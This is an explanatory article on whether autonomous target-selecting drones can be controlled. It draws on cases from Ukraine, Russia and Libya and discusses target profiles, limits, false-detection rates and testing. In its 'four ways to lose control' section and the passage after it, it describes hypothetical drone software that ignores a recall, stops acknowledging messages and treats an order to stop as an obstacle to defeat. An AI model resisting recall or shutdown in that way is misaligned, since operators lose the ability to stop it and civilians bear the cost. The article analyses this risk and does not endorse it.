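# Whether Autonomous Drones That Choose Their Own Targets Can Be Controlled by Operators and Governments

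## What it means to control a drone that chooses its own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Armed forces have used some autonomous weapons, such as landmines and ships' missile defences, for decades. The present concern is mostly with small armed drones. Most military drones still depend on a control link, which connects the drone to its operator by radio, cable or satellite. An enemy who jams a radio link can make the drone useless. A drone that finds its own target does not have that weakness. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have reportedly used such drones, and Russia allegedly used them in a 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia.

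Both operators and governments can have control of these drones. An operator, meaning the person or crew who launches, directs or supervises the drone, has control if they can determine what it does and stop it in time. The government they serve has control if it can decide who commands such weapons and hold those people to its orders. Either can lose control while the other keeps it. A crew may lose contact with a drone over enemy ground while the government still owns the drone, commands the crew and decides whether they launch another. If a brigade turns against its own capital, the government loses control of the brigade's drones, though the crews may still direct them perfectly well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so a loss at a lower level need not spread upwards.

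### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, and the US military define autonomous weapons in nearly the same way. The ICRC (2026) defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". Engaging a target means using force against it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines them as weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 edition said "human operator", but the new edition defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" changes the meaning little.

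The drone's software compares what its sensors detect with a target profile. The profile may be a stored description, such as a certain kind of radar signal, or a category that engineers have trained the software to recognise, such as a tank seen from above. The ICRC, in *Autonomous weapons*, calls the profile a generalized approximation of a type of target. The person who launches the drone therefore chooses a type of target and where the drone will look for it, but in the ICRC's view cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

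A weapon can choose its own targets without artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the common definition is too broad for most purposes because it includes anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s. Such a broad definition makes it harder to draft laws, but it is somewhat useful for thinking about control because it shows that weapons have long been able to choose targets without a person. Armies can now use this capability against a wider range of targets and in more places.

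Three other kinds of system often pass under the same name.

- A remotely piloted drone has an operator who flies it from elsewhere and decides on each attack. It may carry a good deal of automation for take-off, navigation and keeping level.
- A drone with terminal guidance has software that steers it through the last part of an attack on a target a person has chosen. If jamming cuts the link in the final seconds, the drone still hits that target. The US military classes it as semi-autonomous.
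- Software that only recommends targets applies no force. It sifts images and signals and puts a list in front of a person, who then orders a strike by some other weapon.

Whether a weapon is using terminal guidance or acting autonomously depends on what the person selected. Under the US directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and let the weapon choose among the individual vehicles. The group cannot simply be a model of tank, to be attacked wherever the weapon finds one. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons made the same distinction in September 2026, between a formation that personnel have identified themselves and a class of objects from which the system chooses.

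The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous attacks is harder to apply in combat than to define. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate among themselves, against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that a person still selected the targets. The attack has arguably become autonomous, although the operators changed nothing.

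### Human in, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion sorts weapons by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not strike until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the weapon can complete the cycle on its own, but a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation.

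These labels are a poor guide to how much control anyone has. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area and that a commander can switch on and off. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop because it selects and engages targets by itself, though the off switch might seem to put the commander on the loop. It treats the difference between the two labels as one of degree. The same goes for the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which both allow for human control, though no human can monitor and react nearly as fast as they do.

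Having a person in the loop guarantees little control over the drone. Someone who must approve every strike is in the loop by any definition, even if they see only one blurred picture for two seconds before each decision.

A drone's label can also change. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator in practice makes the final decision on each target, which is a human in the loop. If a drone can choose and attack targets alone, only settings and procedures restrict it, and those can change overnight. The UN group took a stricter approach. Its chair recorded that the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals about what a system is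 designed to do.

Officials also use the labels loosely. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS before the Defense Department revised its policy in 2023, pointed out that the policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no fixed level. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a new American targeting doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official asked about the doctrine said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if few enough decisions count as critical.

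The labels also describe only the moment of attack. Suppose a navy checks that only enemy warships are in a stretch of open sea, then sends a drone with no communications link to search it for twenty minutes. Nobody is in or on the loop, yet the crew have a fair idea of what will happen. A supervisor overseeing thirty drones above a town may know much less about what they will do, even with an abort button.

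### Four abilities

Control is the ability to set what the drone may do, know what it is doing, and change or stop it in time. For a government, control also includes deciding who has the authority to do these things.

Drawing on the theory of control in engineering and management, Chin and colleagues similarly define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals, and must have a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates whose goals fit their own. A weapons crew can lack any one of these and still have the rest.

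The crew set the drone's task and limits mostly before launch, choosing the target profile, the area, the duration and the conditions under which it must abort. Under the US directive, an autonomous weapon should complete its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended. If it cannot, it should break off or seek further input from an operator.

To observe a drone, the crew need to know where it is and what it is about to attack, which usually requires a communications link. They also need to understand what they see, because a video feed is of little help to someone who does not know which objects the software tends to confuse.

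A recall, an order sent after launch to abandon the attack, works only if it reaches the drone and the drone acts on it before impact. Chin and colleagues list too little reaction time, too little reach and too little force among the ways control fails.

Authority is the ability that a government exercises directly. Its defence ministry appoints commanders, writes their rules, decides who receives the codes and ammunition, and dismisses or prosecutes those who disobey. It has the other three abilities only through its operators, and only while they follow its orders.

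People disagree about how far one ability can make up for another. A gunner cannot recall a shell, yet we would say that he controls it, because he chose where it would land. The crew of an autonomous drone did not choose the point of impact, so being unable to recall the drone reduces their control more than it reduces the gunner's. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input in earlier phases cannot replace control during use, and that the user must understand both the weapon and its surroundings. Turkey's delegate told the UN group in September 2026 that references to control in its text should not imply constant direct human control at every phase. These positions are compatible. Tight limits can substitute for a recall where the crew know what is in the area and it will not change much during the flight, which is generally true of open sea but not of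 a town.

### Four ways to lose control

*Malfunction* is a loss of control in which the drone carries out its program but strikes something its operator did not intend to hit. For example, a crew sends a drone to hunt self-propelled guns, and it attacks a combine harvester because the harvester, with its long unloading pipe extended, matches the target profile.

*Takeover* is a loss of control in which another person or group gains command of the drone. For example, a technician at a repair depot could copy the encryption keys for a batch of drones and sell the keys. The buyer could then wait until the drones are in the air and order them to return and attack their launch site.

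*Disobedience* is a loss of control in which the machine receives or foresees an order and acts against it to pursue its own objective. For example, headquarters agrees to a ceasefire and recalls a drone sent to destroy a bridge. The drone's software receives the message, calculates that turning back would leave the bridge standing, stops acknowledging messages and flies on. The objective is the machine's "own" only in the sense that its software is pursuing it, and in this example a person supplied it.

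*Nominal control* is a state in which a person has the authority to intervene but lacks the time, information or communications link to do so. For example, an operator might supervise forty drones and have the authority to abort any attack. The operator sees each drone's target three seconds before impact, and five targets appear at once. That is too little time to assess all five, even though nothing has broken or been stolen and everyone has followed the rules.

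Different causes of lost control can look the same from the ground. If a drone ignores a recall, the enemy may have jammed the signal, a thief may have changed the codes, the order may have come too late, or the software may have worked against it. The US directive uses "failure" for many such causes, from human error and coding mistakes to jamming, decoys and cyber-attack. That broad term suits a test programme, which has to reduce all of them, but an argument about who or what is in charge needs to separate them because their remedies have little in common. For example, better training images would have saved the harvester but would not have helped with the stolen keys.

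### Image classifiers and general-purpose models

Whether a drone could disobey depends on what kind of software it runs, and the word "AI" covers two very different kinds.

A narrow image classifier takes a camera frame as a grid of numbers and runs it through a network trained on labelled pictures. The network gives a score for each category it knows, such as 0.91 for "tank" and 0.06 for "truck". If the score for a permitted category passes a threshold, another program steers the drone towards that part of the frame. With a lower threshold, the drone misses fewer tanks but hits more harvesters by mistake. All this can run on a computer small enough to fit in the drone, without any outside connection. Nothing in the classifier represents the operator, the order or what will happen after the strike. A recall goes to the flight software, which either carries it out or has a fault. Such a drone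 can badly misidentify what it sees, but it cannot anticipate an order and prepare for it.

A general-purpose AI model is a large model, such as those behind chatbots and software agents, that can plan and act across many kinds of task. Given an objective in ordinary language, it can break it into steps, use other programs to carry them out, check the results and revise the plan. The plan can take into account an order to stop, or the possibility of one. Researchers who write about "loss of control" usually have these systems in mind. Chin and colleagues, for example, quote one definition in which human oversight fails to constrain "an autonomous, general-purpose AI".

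Models of this kind generally need far more computing power than a small drone carries, so militaries may first use them in command software. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that plan and carry out multi-step actions, and Just Security finds it unclear where these would fall in the Pentagon's categories. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that the department was building a network of AI agents to inform commanders. A future force might well use a planning model at headquarters to assign tasks to drones that carry only classifiers. Any disobedience would then arise in the planning model, and the drones would carry out the tasks it assigned.

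An operator could lose control of a drone even if machines have no will. Lundgren and Wood hold that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a morally relevant sense, and *Warfare* adds that no weapon yet has anything like moral agency. Both may be right, but an operator still cannot recall a drone if the process it executes includes getting around the recall.

One argument for expecting autonomous weapons to disobey is that a machine able to choose targets and plan attacks without people would treat an order to stop as an obstacle to its objective, and would act to avoid or defeat it. If so, a government that armed itself with such machines would have built a force that would obey no government, including the one that built it.

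## What today's drones decide without a person

The armed drones now flying over Ukraine follow a route, compare camera images with stored examples and steer towards whatever matches. They don't make plans, which a machine would have to do before it could resist an order to stop. In most attacks that use AI, a person still picks the target, though Russia has reportedly used drones since 2025 in which software picks it.

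### An attack with terminal guidance

An operator flies the drone towards the front while watching its video feed, decides to attack a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the vehicle from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the link to the operator. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both armies now use it routinely.

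Operators also lose contact for reasons other than jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave the example of the Hornet, a strike drone that connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. When the Hornet dives steeply, its antenna can lose the satellite (Dnes.bg, *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*).

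In this kind of attack, the person makes the most important choice, which is what to destroy. The software decides how to steer and which part of the picture still shows the target. If a truck drives behind some trees and a different truck comes out, the software may follow the wrong one. But the operator sees the target and its surroundings shortly before impact, so they have a good idea of what the drone will hit.

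Software can also help at earlier stages. Ukraine uses drones to intercept Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at its cities. NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) reports that the operator sees several moving targets, selects one and gives the command to engage, and that the interceptor then recognises the Shahed and homes in on it without help.

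People can also choose the target long before the drone reaches it. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents smuggled attack drones into Russia on trucks and launched them at air bases, destroying or damaging as many as 41 aircraft, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Ukraine said some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route using AI, and detonated automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and the type of aircraft, but once those drones lost their signal, their software had to recognise the aircraft.

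### An attack by a drone that picks its own target

Much of what the public knows about Russia's self-targeting drones comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, known as "Flash", a Ukrainian government adviser on radio technology who examines captured drones. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he gives the example of a drone instructed to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees. The operator also supplies an example of what a warehouse looks like, and the software controls everything after launch.

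The drone navigates without a satellite signal by comparing its camera view with stored images of the terrain along its route. Its software finds the best match, takes that as the drone's position and corrects the course. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that computer vision can be unreliable where fighting has changed the terrain. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that errors on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

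**Object detection.** Beskrestnov told NV that the Russian drones usually run YOLOv5 ("you only look once"), a freely available object detector. It processes each video frame in a single pass, draws boxes around the objects it recognises, and gives each box a label and a confidence score. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such a system compares images with examples but does not understand the situation as an operator would. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

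The software compares each object it detects with a target profile and ignores any object whose label is not on its list of targets or whose score is too low. A propane tank beside a block of flats can match the profile as easily as one at an army depot, unless someone has also programmed a limit on where the drone may attack.

**Choice among candidates.** If several objects match, the software needs a rule for choosing one. Beskrestnov's example uses the simplest rule, taking the first match. A programmer could instead have the software choose the highest-scoring object or the one nearest to a planned point. Either way, a person chose the rule without seeing the objects it would be applied to.

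**Final approach.** The software steers towards the chosen object much as in terminal guidance, except that no person has looked at the object.

| Decision | Drone with terminal guidance | Drone that picks its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Where to search | Human | Human, before launch |
| How to get there | Human, or software on a planned route | Machine, on a planned route |
| What kinds of object to attack | Human | Human, before launch |
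| Whether such an object is present | Human, sometimes with software's help | Machine |
| Which object to attack | Human | Machine |
| Whether to go ahead | Human | Machine, under rules set before launch |
| How to steer at the end | Machine | Machine |

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front line. The drones were Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing aircraft made of plywood and simple parts. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

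On 24 August, The New York Times published an investigation of the strike that drew on interviews with Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. According to Hindustan Times' summary, the drones carried video cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none transmitted radio signals. Inside two of the drones, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that hobbyists and students can buy from $249.

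The computers were not encrypted, so specialists could read their contents. They found terrain images for navigation and code specifying what the drone had been trained to attack. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reported that the drones appeared to have been trained to recognise several types of target, including petrol stations. In this attack the software was most likely searching for propane tanks.

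People chose to attack the petrol station, where civilians were likely to be, and chose the time, the route and the types of object the software would look for. The software worked out where the drone was and picked the object to hit, but the drone did not hit it. The Insider reported that the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station. A malfunction in flight therefore caused the deaths, and better target recognition would not have prevented them.

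The drone has been called "fully autonomous", and the evidence that nobody steered it after launch is fairly strong. A drone without an antenna cannot receive radio commands. A fibre-optic cable would also explain the radio silence, and *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reported that Russia was testing a Molniya with one. But an operator flying by cable would have much less need for stored terrain images. Beskrestnov had also described this version of the Molniya before the strike. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reported that he warned on 3 July that Russia had started using it there "en masse".

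The evidence about the drone that killed the three people is weaker. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) noted that the drone's wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the remains of two similar drones, and the reporters photographed the computers inside. The officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was also unencrypted. Specialists on one side of the war inferred what that drone was doing in its last seconds from its code, its course and the other wrecks.

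Accounts also differ on whether people had already selected the target. Amy McAuliffe, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in Salon that the strike showed a "less comprehensive" form of autonomous targeting, because operators selected the petrol station and the software only picked the final aim point. Hindustan Times reported that operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. If the petrol station was the target, the software did something close to terminal guidance, but if it was only a place to search for tanks, the drone was an autonomous weapon under both the ICRC's definition and the Pentagon's. "Fully autonomous" describes the flight well, but people had narrowed the choice of target to a single site before takeoff.

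Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that nobody had previously documented a Russian drone killing civilians after doing all of its own targeting. That claim covers only Russian drones and civilian deaths, so it does not rule out earlier killings by such weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that two years earlier, ten autonomous quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. This was a one-off test, and McAuliffe doubts that the quadcopters selected their own targets, since other reports described them as preprogrammed.

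### The V2U

Before the AI version of the Molniya, Russia had another self-targeting drone, the V2U, a small propeller-driven aircraft that circles or searches an area before diving onto a target. Ukrainian intelligence first noticed it at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, and Russia first used it in combat in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). By mid-May 2025, Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day.

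Ukraine's military intelligence took apart captured Russian V2U drones and published the results in June 2025. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists a wingspan of 1.2 metres, a cruising speed of 60 km/h, a flight time of up to an hour and a Jetson Orin computer. The analysts found a single GPS module, which suggested to them that the drone navigates mainly by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency as saying that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence".

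It is unclear whether the early V2Us used this ability in any particular attack, because they carried a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that let an operator fly them by hand. In September 2025, however, Beskrestnov reported that he had examined three V2Us without a modem. He concluded that the drone no longer had any communications link, according to Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026). An operator could not have chosen those drones' targets during the flight.

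The best-known V2U attack took place in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us formed a circle above the village, apparently recognising each other by colours painted on their wings. They then dived at a cluster of vehicles near a parcel office and at people in a market. Long War Journal suggested that the software may have been unable to tell civilian from military targets, or that its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers often use them.

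Which explanation is correct matters for control. The attack was a malfunction if the software confused the targets, but the drones did what people had told them to do if the developers put civilian cars on the target list. The published accounts of the attack are not enough to tell which happened. Calibre Defence similarly found in June 2025 that the V2U's autonomous targeting was hard to assess because it was unclear what the developers had trained the drone to attack. It expected a drone to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers easily, but to struggle to identify a civilian car carrying soldiers unless it saw people in uniform get in.

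### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many articles about autonomous weapons trace the first killing by such a weapon to Libya in 2020. The evidence is a short passage in a report of more than 500 pages.

In March 2020, forces allied with the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord in Tripoli began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

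The word "or" leaves open whether Kargu-2s or ordinary remotely piloted aircraft attacked the convoys. The passage describes the weapons' programming but identifies no attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target. An operator can also fly the Kargu-2 manually. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* noted that the panel did not establish whether the drone killed anyone or which mode it was in.

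Some accounts cite another sentence in the report as evidence of deaths. According to an article reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from these weapons, though the article acknowledges that the panel never explicitly reported a killing by an unsupervised machine. In the panel's text, the "significant casualties" were among Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, which are vehicles carrying missiles and guns. Their crews may well have died, but the panel did not count deaths or attribute any to a Kargu-2.

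It is also unclear how the panel knew what it reported. Aviation Week's *UN* stated that the claim rested on one confidential source. The panel's footnote citing that source, however, follows a later sentence about the jamming of Haftar's drones, so it may not cover the Kargu-2. İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied that the drone attacked autonomously. In remarks carried by TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said that Turkey's system for issuing the final order was clear. He had an obvious interest in denying it, but the panel's report offers little to test his denial against. The Libyan case shows that the panel believed someone had deployed a weapon able to find its own targets, but it is poor evidence that such a weapon killed anyone on its own.

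### How widely armies use AI guidance

Terminal guidance is spreading quickly. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, Hindustan Times reported. In tests the ministry held that month, each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on to it and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry said that a human decides whether to use the technology.

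The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module called the TFL-1 that adds a camera and target lock to another manufacturer's drone. The operator still selects the target. The company says the module costs from $150, adds 10% to 20% to the price of a drone and raises its hit rate two to five times. Even on the least favourable of these figures, with a drone that costs 20% more and hits twice as often, each hit costs 40% less. These are the seller's figures, but they help explain why armies want the modules.

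The tenfold rise and the company's sales claims don't measure the use of drones that pick their own targets. McAuliffe wrote that no reliable estimates are available of how many drones have AI functions, but that reports suggest they are a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed. She added that neither country has deployed the most advanced systems in large numbers. Ukraine has tested a drone that selects its own targets, in strikes on fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, but the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said it was not in mass production.

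Earlier research found even less autonomy. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that Ukrainian systems "typically do not perform the entire process of finding, selecting, and engaging targets independently". The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that drones with machine vision still relied on people to distinguish targets. Both studies appeared before the strike on Zaporizhzhia and concern the drones used in this war rather than older weapons such as the Harpy.

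Russia's AI Molniyas might overturn these findings, since Beskrestnov said that Russia was using them "en masse", but it is unclear how many there were. He told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas of all kinds every month, while Euromaidan Press put launches in the Zaporizhzhia direction at up to 10 a day. Neither figure shows how many of the drones had AI. In the same NV interview, Beskrestnov said that it would become a huge problem if Russia put the technology on all its Molniyas, which implies that it had not yet done so.

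Attacks in which no person chooses the target have probably moved beyond isolated tests while remaining a small part of the drone war. Their share could grow quickly, because the same aircraft, camera and computer can be used whether or not a person chooses the target. Russia would mainly need to install different software and the small computer to run it.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The most capable autonomous flight software is going into much larger aircraft. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered two models into production, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Hindustan Times reported that the Air Force wants more than 150 of the jets by the end of the decade, at a target price of about $30 million each, roughly a third of what an F-35 fighter costs.

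These jets can carry out more complicated tasks and a much wider range of instructions than a Molniya, but under closer human direction. A Molniya's software can pick a target without a person's approval. In October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave a YFQ-44A high-level tactical instructions in flight, and the jet's software decided how to fly to carry them out in real time. The Air Force calls the YFQ-44A semi-autonomous.

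The Pentagon buys the jets' autonomy software separately from the aircraft and uses common technical standards so that different companies' programs can run on the same jet. The YFQ-44A has already switched in mid-flight between Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's own Lattice. The Air Force can therefore load new tactics without changing the aircraft. It could also change how much the software decides, so knowing a jet's model will not be enough to know which decisions its pilot has left to the software.

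## Setting and testing limits before launch

A drone without a control link flies with the limits people gave it before launch. If a school bus drives into the search area, the crew probably won't know, and they couldn't narrow the area or change the target even if they did. Nearly all their control comes from what they load into the drone and how well they can predict what its software will do.

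Several groups share that control. Engineers train the object detector, perhaps months before the flight. A headquarters may pick the area and the kind of target, while the crew load the mission and launch the drone. The crew can select "tank" from the drone's list, but they can't change what the software recognises as a tank, and they may not know which other vehicles it tends to mistake for one.

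### The limits an operator can set

The target profile limits what the drone may attack. That limit fails if the software mistakes a civilian object for a permitted target, or if it identifies the object correctly but the attack is still wrong. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the 2023 rewrite of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, gave Schneider an example of the second failure in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A missile that homes in on radar will destroy the radar it finds, even one on the roof of a school or hospital, because its target profile contains nothing about the building underneath.

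The permitted area is typically a shape drawn on a map and stored as coordinates. The software repeatedly compares the drone's estimated position with the boundary, and turns the drone back or blocks an attack if the drone is outside. That estimate can be badly wrong if jamming blocks satellite positioning, because a simple drone then estimates its position from its last known location, its heading and its airspeed. If the wind then shifts by 5 metres a second, after ten minutes the drone will be 3 kilometres from its estimated position, and it may be searching a village while the software detects no breach of the boundary. An enemy can also broadcast false satellite signals, which shift the estimate without causing an obvious fault. A drone that also navigates by camera can correct some of these errors.

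The boundary has to apply to the target as well as the drone. A drone flying at 300 metres with its camera pointing 30 degrees below the horizon sees a vehicle about 520 metres ahead. If the software has the camera angle wrong by 2 degrees, it misplaces the vehicle by about 45 metres, enough to put the vehicle on the wrong side of a boundary that follows a road.

Even a perfectly enforced boundary is only as reliable as the information people used to draw it. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled a military facility, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A drone given the same data would have had the same wrong target, and better steering would not have prevented the strike.

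A time limit sets when the drone may attack and when it must stop. An onboard timer is easy to build and hard to disturb from outside. The main weakness is that the area can change before the time runs out. A crew that allows an hour assumes that a road without civilians at launch will stay that way throughout. A shorter limit makes that assumption safer and gives position errors less time to grow. The crew must also decide in advance what the drone does when its time is up, such as flying home or crashing in an empty field.

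Limiting the number of attacks is simple for a single drone. A drone that explodes on its target can attack only once, and one that carries four bombs needs a counter that locks the release. A swarm is harder to limit. If a crew sends thirty drones to destroy five tanks, the drones must exchange messages about which tanks they have already hit, and jamming can block those messages. The swarm could then make thirty attacks even though each drone kept to its limit of one.

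Abort conditions make the drone break off an attack, for example if its software detects people near the target or if its estimated position becomes too uncertain. But they work only if the software detects the problem. A camera can't see people under a roof, and under a simple rule the attack continues unless the software detects someone. At 60 km/h, the cruising speed of the Russian V2U, a drone also covers its last 100 metres in six seconds, which may be too little time to avoid someone who steps out of a doorway.

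The US directive allows a weapon that can't stay within its limits to request further input from an operator instead of breaking off the attack, but a drone with no link to its operator can only break off.

### A worked example of false detections

Suppose a drone searches a district for tanks and passes 200 civilian vehicles and 2 tanks. Its software detects 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. On average, it will make 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 correct detections and 200 × 0.01 = 2 false ones. About half of the vehicles it flags as tanks will be civilian, even though it classifies 99% of civilian vehicles correctly, because the drone passes 100 civilian vehicles for every tank.

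If the drone attacks the first vehicle it flags, and the vehicles appear in random order, it will hit a civilian one on slightly under half of its flights. A crew who knew only the two accuracy figures might expect far fewer mistakes. They also need an estimate of how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

The crew can reduce the errors by searching a smaller area, but how much this helps depends on whether they know where the tanks are.

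| Search area | Civilian vehicles | Tanks | False detections expected | Correct detections expected | Civilian share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district | 200 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 51% |
| A quarter of it, around the tanks | 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 21% |
| One field and the track beside it | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 5% |
| A quarter of it, chosen at random | 50 | 0.5 on average | 0.5 | 0.475 | 51% |
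| A quarter of it, after the tanks have left | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |

A randomly chosen quarter of the district contains fewer civilian vehicles but also, on average, fewer tanks, so the proportion of mistakes stays the same. If the tanks have left by the time the drone arrives, every detection is false. A small area therefore protects civilians best when the crew have recent information about the target and the drone arrives quickly.

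The crew could also raise the minimum confidence score. If that cut false detections to 0.1% of civilian vehicles and correct ones to 80% of tanks, the drone would average 0.2 false detections and 1.6 correct ones across the district. The civilian share of detections would fall to 11%, but the drone would miss more tanks. A commander who badly needs to stop those tanks therefore has a reason to keep the minimum low.

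### What testing can prove

Testers could try to measure the drone's failure rate before anyone uses it. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* when *p* is small. A hundred trials without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails.

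At 50 test flights a day, 30,000 flights would take 600 days. One flight can test the software on many vehicles, which saves time. However, a low error rate per vehicle can still mean frequent errors in use. If the software mistook 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles for a tank, a drone that passed 200 civilian vehicles would have about a 2% chance of at least one false detection. An army that flew a thousand such missions could expect about 20 false detections.

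The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the army will use the drone. Thirty thousand passes over the same fifty vehicles on a dry test range provide little evidence of how the drone will perform with other vehicles in smoke or snow. Simulation can add variety at little cost, but the result then depends on how closely the simulated images match those from a real camera.

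Decoys are harder to allow for because the enemy chooses them to make the software fail. Testers can't rely on past trials to estimate the failure rate, because it changes with the decoys the enemy uses. It could rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3 within a month if the enemy finds a shape or pattern that the software mistakes for a tank. The US directive requires testing in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, but testers can try only the countermeasures they think of.

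After a software update, the 30,000 clean trials apply to a version that the army no longer uses. Retraining the detector to recognise a new type of vehicle, for example, can change its scores for all the others. Testers can run old recordings through the new version to catch some errors, but they will miss those that appear only in new surroundings. An army that updates its drones every few weeks to keep up with the enemy will not have time for 30,000 new flights between versions.

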